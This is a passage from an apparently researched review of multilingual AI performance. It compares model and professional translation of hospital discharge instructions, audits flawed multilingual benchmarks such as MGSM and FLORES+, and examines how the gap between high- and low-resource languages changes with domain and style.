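Models may have seen the articles during training because they are public, so Da Silva and Eicher compared articles published before each model's cutoff (the date its training data end) with later ones. The gap was 0.076 for the older articles and 0.086 for the newer ones. The difference is small and its interval just reaches zero, but if contamination explained the gap, the gap would be larger for the older articles. If anything, familiar text makes models look slightly more even across languages than they are, which is a reason for caution about leaflets that have been online for years. The comparison excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro because all 150 articles predate its cutoff.

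The choice of publisher could also inflate the models' scores. Religious publications may make up an unusually large part of the text available in a language such as Fon, so a model might do better on them than on a government notice. Da Silva and Eicher ran a similar test on three of the five models using FLORES-200, the set of translated news and travel passages that Tencent's researchers used for *Hy-MT3*. On questions that require a local inference, the gap from English was 0.156, against 0.126 on the religious articles. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the passage lengths and questions differ. The languages ranked in a similar order, though, with a rank correlation of 0.763, and the models again did worst in Fon, Aymara and Quechua.

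Differences between the studies may explain why Tencent's researchers found only tiny gaps on the same passages. They compared well-supported languages with less-supported ones, and every translation pair included English, so their comparison is closer to a net gap, which is also small in da Silva and Eicher's main test. They also tested newer models and used a language model as the judge.

A small side experiment gives the starkest result for the lowest-resource languages. Da Silva and Eicher asked four of the models 36 questions without showing them any article, and the models averaged 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese, 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Quechua and 0.006 in Fon. In Samoan, however, which is in the same class as Aymara, the models gained as much as in Portuguese. Thirty-six questions are too few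 for precise figures, but in at least one language a professionally translated, carefully edited article gave these models almost no help.

Human raters gave only partial support. Da Silva and Eicher recruited English speakers through a crowdsourcing site and kept ratings from 177 of them. The raters needed no other language because every answer was in English. They agreed poorly on how good individual answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.072 for adequacy and at most 0.154 on any question, far below the 0.67 the researchers had wanted.

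The raters' judgements were more informative when they compared two answers from the same model to the same question, one based on an article in a higher-resource language and the other on a lower-resource version. They preferred the higher-resource answer in 85 of 138 cases (61.6%). This supports the direction of the gap, but its size is hard to confirm because the raters disagreed when scoring single answers. An analysis by two other language models suggests that the most common fault was a correct but incomplete answer.

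### Hospital instructions marked by professional translators

Hospitals mostly need translations out of English, so a model that can read an article and answer in English meets only part of a patient's needs. In an early test of translation out of English, *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*, Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) translated 20 standardised instructions for children's conditions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. The machines matched professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but not in Haitian Creole, where the rate of potentially serious clinical errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for professionals.

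*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used real hospital documents rather than standard texts. The researchers took 34 sets of discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital gave to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The researchers then split the documents into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

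Two other professional translators for each language marked the sections without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated them. The same translator marked both versions of each document, though not consecutively, so a strict marker would be equally strict with both. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy (accuracy and completeness), meaning and severity of errors. A severity mark of 3 or lower counted as a clinically impactful error, one likely to harm the patient or to impair or delay care. When a translator could not judge the clinical effect, two paediatricians did.

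| Language | Sections with an impactful error, machine | Sections with an impactful error, human | Whole documents with at least one, machine | Whole documents with at least one, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, machine translation and professional translators made impactful errors equally often in the 148 sections. In Somali, 33 of the 34 machine-translated documents had at least one. The errors that Martos and colleagues quote are glaring. An instruction to check that a nasogastric tube (a feeding tube through the nose) is in the right place became an instruction about a test tube, and "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry." In another case, the translation for a family described their child as in the "yellow zone"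 but left out the advice to take rescue medication.

Martos and colleagues also ran a non-inferiority test, which Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not, with a margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale. The Spanish machine translations stayed within the margin for adequacy and severity of errors, narrowly missed it for meaning and clearly failed on fluency. Machine translations into the other three languages failed on all four measures. In Somali they scored 1.7 to 2.1 points below the professional translations, about ten times the margin.

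The professional translators also made errors, so human translation is not a perfect standard. Even so, the difference between machine and human translation was 0 percentage points in Spanish and 79 in Somali. A 79-point difference would be unexpected if the gap had closed for all standardised health documents by the time of the test.

### Objections to the hospital study

A defender of parity would first object that Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation system, not a large language model. Martos and colleagues chose it after the hospital's language staff compared it with a language model on two documents per language and preferred it. The hospital's informatics leaders also worried that a language model would invent content. Conventional translation services seem to struggle far more than language models with low-resource languages, as Microsoft Translator did in Tencent's tests.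 The 92% figure for Somali therefore probably greatly overstates the errors a current language model would make.

Language models from the same period still had this problem. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse et al., 2025), 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations by ChatGPT-4o without knowing their source. They gave it its lowest ratings in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, it averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professional translators. In Bengali, which researchers have traditionally counted as poorly represented, it scored 3.6 and the professionals 3.5. It also matched them in Spanish.

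Brewster and colleagues show that switching to a language model did not remove the gap in late 2024. Their evidence is weaker on formal text, since they used 20 free-text instructions that physicians had written for individual patients, at about the reading level of the last years of high school. The gap also appeared in editing time. Professional linguists usually saved a lot of time by correcting ChatGPT's drafts instead of translating from scratch, taking 3.5 minutes instead of 18 in Arabic. The Armenian drafts needed so much work that correcting them took 11.2 minutes instead of 13.0, a difference that was not statistically significant.

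It is less clear whether Martos and colleagues tested formal, standardised text. Of their 34 documents, 27 came entirely from templates, six were free text and one mixed the two. Most of the sample is therefore standardised in the relevant sense, and the results can't be dismissed as those of hurried notes. But these documents differ from the leaflets that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested. Public health agencies edit their leaflets carefully for a general audience, while templates in daily use are often harder to read and less complete. Martos and colleagues report a single set of results for all 34 documents, so any difference between templated and free-text instructions is unknown.

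Tests on more carefully edited health text also find serious errors. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate on sentences from World Health Organization documents and hospital discharge summaries. Native speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya rated 38.5% of the translated WHO sentences inadequate, compared with 46.6% of the discharge sentences, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings. In Tigrinya, Google Translate repeatedly translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in both WHO and discharge text.

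These rates are too high to apply to ordinary documents, because Nigatu and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that back-translation had flagged as doubtful and others with many medical terms. The system tested is again a dedicated translator. But the WHO sentences are official and edited, and a wrong word for a common drug will recur however well the rest of the leaflet is written.

The results for Chinese are the hardest to explain by the amount of training data. Chinese has a larger share of Common Crawl than Spanish, yet 52% of its machine-translated sections contained an impactful error. The rate was 41% for Vietnamese, which is also high-resource by Anyaegbuna and colleagues' cut-off. If plentiful text were enough, both rates should have been close to that of Spanish. Martos and colleagues suggest that differences in sentence structure between English and Chinese make translation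 harder. Their markers differed between languages, so they advise against comparing languages and put more trust in the comparison between machine and human translations within each language.

On that comparison, the machine's rate of impactful errors exceeded the professionals' by 32 percentage points in Chinese, 27 in Vietnamese and 79 in Somali. With Chinese instead of Spanish as the high-resource baseline, the net gap for Somali falls from 79 points to 47. That is still large, but a good part of the gap that seemed to come from scarce data comes instead from the language's difference from English, or from a fault of this particular system.

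Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found much better results in Chinese. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, they tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions and found at least 90% of sentences accurate in both Spanish and Chinese. Some of the contrast with Martos and colleagues may come from grading whole sections rather than sentences. If 90% of sentences are accurate and the errors fall at random, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain at least one faulty sentence (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). This can't be the full explanation, since at least 90% of Spanish sentences were also accurate and only 7% of Spanish sections were at fault.

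Russian did worse than Chinese in the same study, even though it is one of the languages with the most text on the web. According to *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI in health interpreting, about 89% of ChatGPT-4's Russian sentences and 80% of Google Translate's were accurate. The review gives complexity as the likely cause, rather than how widely people use the language. The Chinese and Russian results show why comparing a low-resource language with Spanish alone can exaggerate the effect of scarce data, because Spanish is an unusually easy target for English-trained systems.

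### Human marks for more recent systems

Human marking is slow, so the systems it covers are often out of date by publication. Wu, Mackey and colleagues published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* in April 2026, but they used the versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate that were publicly available in September 2024. Professional medical translators marked four sets of instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19, and the translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT-4's. Four short texts are a very small sample, and the translators did not mark a human version for comparison.

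This result reverses what Brewster and colleagues found for Haitian Creole in 2024, when ChatGPT made more serious errors than Google Translate. Merx and colleagues and Tencent's researchers also found that language models have since overtaken dedicated translation systems in low-resource languages on automatic measures. Anyaegbuna and colleagues' scores make it likely that the 33.3% error rate in Creole has fallen considerably, but measuring the new rate would require repeating the 2024 test with the same documents, a current model and human markers.

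*Labadain-MedQA* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2026) reports a careful human comparison for another low-resource language, Tetun. De Jesus and Nunes used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a somewhat newer model that Google released in 2025, to translate medical questions and answers into Tetun. Half of the sample they checked came from flashcards for medical students and half from an online medical reference for patients. Both are edited, factual text, though with more technical vocabulary than most leaflets. They gave the model ten sample translations to imitate, then had it correct its own spelling using rules and a word list, so the translations should be better than a clinic would get from a simple request.

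Two native Tetun-speaking health professionals marked 100 short texts for medical accuracy and fluency without knowing which translations were human. A professional translator's versions averaged 4.43 out of 5 and the model's 4.02, a statistically significant difference of 0.41 (p < 0.001). That is about twice the margin of 0.2 that Martos and colleagues allowed, but far smaller than the gap of about 2 points they found in Somali, and close to the 0.38 by which their system trailed professionals on fluency in Spanish. De Jesus and Nunes had no Spanish translations marked in the same way, so their result shows that the model was worse than a person in Tetun, but not that it was worse in Tetun than in a high-resource language.

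The same limit applies in reverse to *HealMed*, where the human marks favour parity. Medical experts rated machine translations of 1,000 test items in each of eight languages, and the averages were 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.71 for fluency and 4.88 for completeness. Swahili had the lowest marks on all three measures, although the models did well on Swahili questions. *HealMed* warns against treating the marks as a ranking, because there were no human translations to compare and different experts marked each language. The amount of correction did not follow resource level. The experts changed 1.0% of the words in Spanish, 9.1% in Thai and 12.1% in German, although the German figure includes repairs to formatting.

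## The case that faulty tests create much of the gap

A model can lose points in Swahili because it reads Swahili poorly or because the Swahili question contains an error. Da Silva and Eicher used professional translations to avoid such errors, but many popular multilingual tests consist of unchecked machine translations of English questions. Some researchers think errors in the tests, and in the programs that mark the answers, create much of the measured gap.

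### Maths problems in eleven languages

The clearest example is *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), in which Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google re-examined MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), 250 English word problems professionally translated into ten other languages. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it, and the arithmetic should be the same in every language. Developers have used MGSM since 2022 to report their models' performance across languages.

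The Google group gave the problems to eleven models, using a standard prompt and a marking script from Kaggle, a data-science website. English scores ran from 94.4% to 98.8%. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. Five of the eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lowest in French. French has far more digital text than Swahili, so scarce data can't explain the result.

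### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

Some translations changed the math problem. One English problem reads, "One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price." The German version applies the discount to each additional glass. Sixteen glasses cost $64 under the English wording and $50 under the German, so a model that understood the German correctly would be marked wrong. Another German question asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not.

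Some of the English originals were faulty too. The expected answer to one problem, about how many fish two people caught, is correct only if starfish count as fish. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English problems to remove mistakes and ambiguities. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a later study that used the corrected test, reports that the corrections changed an average of 15.8% of the questions across languages, or about 40 per language.

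The marking script also marked correct answers wrong. It deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and takes the last number after a word such as "Answer". This works in English, but a model answering in French may write two thousand as 2.000, which the script reads as 2, or 18 dollars as 18,00, which it reads as 1800. In Bengali, models often used Bengali digits, which the script does not convert. Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's smaller models, scored 45.2% in Bengali with the Kaggle script and 86.4% with a better one.

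For GPT-5 in French, the two faults mattered about equally. The better script alone raised its score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and the corrected questions alone raised it to 88.0%. Together they raised it to 98.4%, three questions below its English score.

### The corrected results

| Model | Largest difference between languages, original test | Largest difference, corrected test | Lowest score after correction |
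|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 points | 1.2 points | Bengali and French, 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.6 | French and Swahili, 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 | Thai, 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.4 | 5.6 | Telugu, 94.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 17.6 | 8.8 | Telugu, 90.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.4 | 12.0 | Swahili, 85.2% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 22.0 | 18.4 | Swahili, 81.2% |

The gap nearly disappeared for the three strongest models, and none of them scored highest in English. Smaller models still had a gap, and their lowest scores were in Swahili and Telugu, which Peter and colleagues class as low-resource.

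The corrections mostly closed the gap between English and the other languages. They did much less to the gap between high- and low-resource languages, because the faults were not mainly in the low-resource ones. On the original test, GPT-5 averaged 94.0% in the four low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai) and 89.9% in the four high-resource languages other than English (German, Spanish, French and Chinese). After the corrections, it averaged 99.0% in the low-resource group and 99.2% in the high-resource group. For GPT OSS 20B, the gap between the same two groups grew slightly, from 5.2 to 6.1 points. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, as its gap fell from 12.8 points to 4.0, largely because of the Bengali digits.

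The MGSM correction is therefore a strong reason for caution about any gap measured relative to English, but it is weaker evidence that faulty tests create the gap between high- and low-resource languages.

### Translation errors in other tests

MGSM was translated by professionals, but many larger tests rely on machine translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines well-known English tests that the DeepL service translated into 20 official EU languages. In one French item, DeepL translated the moral judgement "Wrong" as "Faux", meaning false. In a Slovenian maths problem, it changed feet to metres, which ruined the calculation.

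GPT-5.2, the best of the researchers' automatic error-markers, found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when a translation contained an error, even after the researchers allowed for whether the model could solve the English original. They estimate that errors lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points overall. The ranking of models barely changed, so a faulty test may still show which model is best while understating how well all of them do. The 4.3-point estimate is rough, because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional linguists about where the errors were.

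Retranslating the tests gives a similar figure. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, retranslated four popular tests into as many as eight Eastern and Southern European languages. Some earlier versions translated questions and answer options separately, so a gendered adjective ending could give the answer away or rule it out. Mid-sized models scored higher on the new versions, with gains from 0.94 points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) to 3.42 points on Winogrande (a test of common sense).

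Test errors that lower scores by a few points could explain most of a small gap. *HealMed* found gaps of only 1.9 to 5.5 points among proprietary models, but medical experts had reviewed its translations, so errors are a less likely explanation there. Errors of that size could not explain the 60-point gap between Spanish and Yoruba that Ojewale and colleagues measured on a reading test. Faulty translations may lower scores more in low-resource languages, though. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi of XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In that analysis, inconsistent translations did the most harm in low-resource languages, with accuracy gaps of up to 10 points.

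Errors in tests can also inflate a model's scores. Thellmann and colleagues cite work by Choenni and others suggesting that machine-translated tests may overestimate what models can do, especially in low-resource languages. Automatic scoring can also hide a gap by missing a dangerous error.

### Audits of FLORES+ and the Icelandic tests

Tencent's researchers used FLORES-200, as did da Silva and Eicher. Its current version is FLORES+, whose creators claim a translation quality of over 90%. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker each of Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw (spoken mainly in northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani to check the first 50 sentences in their language.

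| Language | Sentences judged correct, out of 50 | Quality score | Quality score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 40% | 71% |

The test's creators never published their scoring formula, so Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own scores. Only Asante Twi reached 90%, and only on the measure that adjusts for length. One sentence about police asking protesters to return to the pavement because of traffic was translated into Jinghpaw as police telling people to organise the houses that blocked the way.

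If a reference is this poor, a correct machine translation will lose marks for differing from it. Reference errors would therefore tend to widen the gap for languages like Jinghpaw, although Japanese, a high-resource language, also had four critical errors. Fifty sentences and one checker per language are too few to estimate how common such errors are across the 200 languages.

Taguchi and colleagues also made fake translations that contained only the names in each English sentence and a filler word. These earned some BLEU points in every language they tested, because the reference translations often contain the same names. But the average was 0.29 on what appears to be a scale of 0 to 100, which is too little to distort any comparison. They found a more serious problem when they trained a translation model on recorded Jinghpaw narratives. Its BLEU score for translating such narratives into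 English rose from 2.29 to 12.95, while its score on FLORES+ fell from 13.95 to 5.48. A developer who chose between the two versions by their FLORES+ scores would therefore have rejected the one that translated the narratives better.

Icelandic has about 400,000 speakers and an unusually active language-technology community. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues had three Icelandic linguists check samples from 12 tests that public leaderboards use or have used. The linguists found no valid items among 250 from the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a story. Fewer than 10% of the MMLU sample was valid, although that sample had only 28 items. One science question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

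Tests that people had translated or checked were generally much better. The human-translated Winogrande sample had no severely flawed items. Experts translated Belebele, the reading test that Ojewale and colleagues used, without machine help, according to its creators. But in one Icelandic item, the correct answer, the country Turkey, appears as the word for the bird, and Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

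They did not measure how much these faults change models' scores. A model may still work out the right answer from clumsy Icelandic, so a test with few valid items does not necessarily produce a large false gap.

### Gaps in tests that native speakers checked

If bad translations created most of the gap, it should nearly disappear once native speakers correct the questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a maths test in 15 languages. Native speakers corrected machine drafts of 100 problems and adapted currencies, units and names. Each problem is a template that can produce millions of versions with different numbers, so a model can't simply recall the answer.

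The gap remained in the open-weight models tested. Of the language features, the number of Common Crawl pages mattered most. For a model of average size, the odds of a correct answer were roughly 2.2 times as high in a language with about seven times as many pages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 92.1% in English and 31.9% in Marathi, which has some 80 million speakers in India. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning switched on, scored 98.0% and 90.2%.

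Answer extraction could still explain part of the gap. The prompt asked models to put the final number in a box, and they did so in 94.5% of cases in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues marked answers without a readable box as wrong. But they also searched anywhere in the models' working for the numbers that a correct solution needs. Models with less data on a language were less likely to produce those numbers, so formatting doesn't account for the whole gap.

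*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) extended MGSM to languages with less text than those in the Google study. With reasoning set as low as possible, GPT-5 scored 96.8% in English, 90.7% in Swahili, 74.6% in Yoruba and 46.8% in Twi. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 77.8% of the same Twi questions correctly, so most of them must be solvable as written, and bad translation can't be the main reason for GPT-5's score. Changing the numbers and adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores more in low-resource languages, with a median drop among five proprietary models of 13.5 points in Twi and 4.7 in Chinese. Part of the original score may therefore have come from familiarity with the published questions.

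The nearly equal scores across languages on the corrected MGSM therefore depend partly on which languages the test includes. Its only African language, Swahili, is again one in which strong models do well.

### Ceilings, short problems and repairs by models

GPT-5 got four of the 250 corrected Swahili problems wrong and one of the English ones. When scores are this close to 100%, a real difference in ability would barely show, which is called a ceiling effect. Peter and colleagues acknowledge this and say that harder tests "might still reveal significant disparities." Enevoldsen and colleagues measured the effect in their own data by dropping every model that scored 90% or more in English. The gap still narrowed as models grew, but the ceiling effect accounted for a quarter to a third of the narrowing in the full results.

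School maths also needs little language. A model has to read a few short sentences and write a number, and it can do the working in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted the errors that a large Qwen3 model made on translated competition maths. In French, Russian and Thai, every error came from faulty reasoning rather than misunderstanding the question. When they had open models translate harder passages through other languages and back into English, the models scored above 88 out of 100 on high-resource languages and below 50 on low-resource ones. Most of those passages depend on implied meaning, politeness or slang, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a model translates leaflets. A maths score in Swahili is also a poor guide, because translating a leaflet means writing whole paragraphs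 that a parent can follow.

The way Peter and colleagues repaired MGSM raises a further doubt. They looked for faults in the questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, and repeated the process until models could solve them. This finds real mistakes, but it would also replace a correct Telugu sentence that was merely hard for the models with one that is easier for them. It also misses faults that don't stop models from solving a question. One German problem had Thursday instead of Tuesday, but most models solved it anyway, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the question.

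They consider any advantage to Gemini negligible because all the strong models solve nearly everything, and GPT-5 and Claude improved about as much as Gemini. The rewritten questions could still have given all of these models an advantage. The better marking script avoids this problem because it doesn't change the questions, and it accounts for more than half of GPT-5's gain in French. In Swahili, the script made no difference to GPT-5, and its whole gain, from 95.2% to 98.4%, came from the rewritten questions. Native speakers would have to review those questions to show how much of the gain came from removing mistakes.

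## How the gap changes with domain and style

Researchers agree that models handle some kinds of text better than others, but disagree about whether the kind of text also changes the gap between languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues limit their finding of parity to formal patient education, so the gap between Spanish and Haitian Creole could still be wide in other text, such as chat messages. If the gap were similar in every kind of text, parity in patient leaflets would suggest a small gap in chat messages too.

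### What a test of the gap needs

In the invented example given earlier, Haitian Creole's net gap was 3 points on leaflets and 18 on chat. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the language depends on the kind of text. If Creole's chat score were 77 instead of 62, chat would be equally harder for the model in both languages. Spanish would fall from 94 on leaflets to 80 on chat and Creole from 91 to 77, so the gap would stay at 3. If a study reports only the average drop on chat, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

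To detect whether the gap between high- and low-resource languages changes with the kind of text, researchers need to test the same model in at least one language of each type, on both formal and informal text, and mark all the results in the same way. They also need to report the four resulting scores separately, but several studies that collected the right data published only averages.

Whether the gap changes can also depend on how it is measured. In the second case, Creole has 9 errors per hundred on leaflets against 6 for Spanish, and 23 on chat against 20. The gap is 3 points in both domains, but Creole has 1.5 times as many errors as Spanish on leaflets and 1.15 times as many on chat. The choice of measure matters most when scores are high, as they tend to be for leaflets, because a difference of a few points can then mean twice as many errors.

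### Cancer leaflets and vaccine statements

Anyaegbuna and colleagues studied eleven American Cancer Society leaflets and eleven CDC vaccine statements. After back-translation, the leaflets averaged 0.984 on LaBSE and the vaccine statements 0.919 (p < 0.001). This 0.065 difference is about sixteen times the 0.004 difference between the high- and low-resource language groups, and it exceeds the 0.05 that the researchers treat as meaningful. The four models' translations also agreed with one another more closely on the cancer leaflets (0.982 against 0.909). The researchers suggest that the leaflets use simpler, more declarative language.

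Both kinds of document are official, edited and written for the public, so formality can't explain the difference. The result shows that formal health text varies widely, and that the choice of leaflet can matter far more than the choice between Spanish and Creole.

The study's data can show whether the gap between languages varies with document type, because all four models translated both kinds of document into all eight languages. But the main text reports scores by document type only as averages over languages, and scores by language only as averages over document types. An opposite gap in the cancer leaflets could therefore hide a gap in the vaccine statements. The translations and scores are on GitHub, so anyone can calculate the scores for each language and document type.

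In the meantime, the published standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from their average, give a hint. A small standard deviation limits how far apart the average scores for the two document types can be. If half the scores in a language average 0.98 and the other half 0.91, the standard deviation must be at least half the difference, or 0.035, even if the scores within each half are identical.

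The standard deviation of agreement between models is 0.019 in Arabic, so the two document types can differ there by at most about 0.038. That is roughly half the average difference of 0.073, so document type matters less in Arabic than in most of the other languages. The low- and high-resource groups, however, have almost the same standard deviation (0.059 and 0.060). If the vaccine statements were much harder in Creole and Tagalog than in Spanish, the low-resource scores should be more spread out. This is weak evidence, because other things also spread the scores, but it suggests that document type did not change the gap much.

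The effect of document type also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5's back-translation scores have a standard deviation of 0.013, so its averages for the two document types can differ by at most about 0.026. The difference must therefore average at least 0.078 across the other three models.

### Law, news and fiction

Differences look larger between more distant kinds of text. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models had average BLEU scores of 39.5 for law, 26.7 for medicine and 12.4 for literature. This is consistent with formal, regular text being easier to translate, and the researchers attribute the higher legal score to the regular structure of legal writing.

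Sayeedi and colleagues used a separate test set for each domain, and the sets do not appear to cover the same languages. Their medical example is translation from English into French, with BLEU scores of about 34, while their literary example is translation from English into Kazakh, with scores of 1.32 and 3.25, which they call unusable. The low average for literature may therefore be due as much to Kazakh as to literary style. They acknowledge that they did not adjust for training resources or for the difficulty of each language pair. We can't tell from their figures whether the gap is smaller in legal text, and the figures are weak evidence even of how much harder literature is to translate.

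The gap of 7 to 12 points that Merx and colleagues found in the OpenWHO study applies only to health courses. They tested news and fiction in five other languages (Bulgarian, Serbian, Swahili, Tamil and Zulu), so Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages of 55.3 on health and 54.8 on news don't show which domain is easier.

The news and fiction results, however, cover the same five languages and the same models. None of the five has as much web text as Spanish, but Bulgarian has far more than Zulu or Swahili. The table shows how many chrF points higher each system scores in Bulgarian than in the other language, first on news and then on fiction.

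| System | Lead over Zulu | Lead over Swahili | Lead over Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6, then 6.6 | 6.1, then 5.6 | 15.6, then 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9, then 9.4 | 5.4, then 5.0 | 14.3, then 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.6, then 16.7 | 7.0, then 7.1 | 14.4, then 16.7 |
| NLLB-200 (largest version) | 1.4, then 2.1 | 8.8, then 4.0 | 14.3, then 17.7 |

Fiction is harder than news. Gemini's average over the five languages falls by 4.2 points from news to fiction, and NLLB's by 10.6. But for the three language models, Bulgarian's lead over Zulu and Swahili changes by at most about a point. Its lead over Tamil grows by 1 to 3 points, so fiction may widen that gap slightly. The size of each lead is hard to interpret by itself because chrF treats languages with long words differently from languages with short ones. The change in a lead between two kinds of text is a safer measure.

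This is some of the best published evidence on the question, and it suggests that a harder kind of text lowers scores by similar amounts in every language. The evidence is limited because news and fiction are both edited prose, unlike the messages family members send each other.

### Conversation and social media

Three of the four OpenWHO researchers later tested informal writing. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) examined whether models translate better when the user specifies the audience and tone. They mainly used 504 English sentences from the BOUQuET test, which ranges from how-to articles to conversations and social media posts. Several models translated each sentence into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without an instruction such as "Translate as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends."

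Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores out of 100, one for how much of the meaning survives and one for "adaptedness", or how well the tone suits the situation. As a check, one native speaker per language marked 160 translations. Their marks for meaning matched Gemini's closely in French (a correlation of 0.87) and less closely in Khmer (0.73). The two scores usually moved together, but not in conversation, where they differed by more than 20 points for about a fifth of the items. The Khmer marker gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for tone, commenting "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

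The table gives the scores of Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller models, with no instruction. Merx and colleagues report them as differences from NLLB's scores, averaged over the five languages.

| Kind of text | Meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous web text | 84.3 | 82.3 |
| How-to articles and instructions | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| Social media comments | 82.3 | 72.7 |
| Social media posts | 81.1 | 74.9 |
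| Narration | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Conversation | 78.5 | 66.0 |

How-to text, the closest thing here to a patient leaflet, scored only 2 points higher than conversation for meaning but 16 points higher for tone. A test that checks only whether the facts are preserved would therefore find little difference between the two kinds of text, even though a reader of the Creole chat might find the translation stiff or rude.

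The researchers tested every language on every kind of text, so they could measure how the gap varies with the kind of text, but their tables break the scores down only by one or the other. The language averages are still informative, because conversation and social media make up about 44% of the sentences. Gemma 3 12B scored 93.5 for meaning in French and 61.1 in Javanese. The newer Gemma 4 31B scored 96.0 and 92.4, and GPT-5.4 scored 96.2 and 89.7. The two stronger models therefore have gaps of about 4 to 7 points in Javanese, which leaves limited room for a very wide gap on the informal part.

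Results for Gemma 3 27B on WMT24++, the collection that also supplied the news and fiction in the OpenWHO study, give an indirect measure of the interaction. They are reported by language and by kind of text, but only as the gain from adding an instruction. A model can gain 20 points for tone only if it scored at least 20 points below the maximum without the instruction. Average tone scores with instructions were between 95 and 97, close to the maximum, so the gain is a reasonable estimate of how far the model fell short without them.

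| Kind of text | French | Indonesian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +21.0 | +26.1 | +19.9 |
| Speech | +12.4 | +16.2 | +11.6 |
| Fiction | +7.7 | +12.0 | +8.0 |
| News | −1.1 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

The model loses 22 more points on social media than on news in French, 24 more in Indonesian and 20 more in Ukrainian. The difference is large and similar in all three languages, and slightly smaller in Ukrainian than in French, even though Ukrainian has much less web text. The evidence is limited to tone, because the gains for meaning depended on the judge seeing the instruction. Without it, the judge's meaning scores for French and Khmer on the BOUQuET sentences went down instead of up. French, Indonesian and Ukrainian are also much better resourced than Haitian Creole.

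The evidence is less clear for languages with less text. Merx and colleagues conclude that very low-resource languages such as Gujarati and Zulu benefit little from instructions, but in their appendix the gains for tone with Gemma 3 27B are 17.8 points in Gujarati and 14.2 in Zulu, compared with 14.0 in French.

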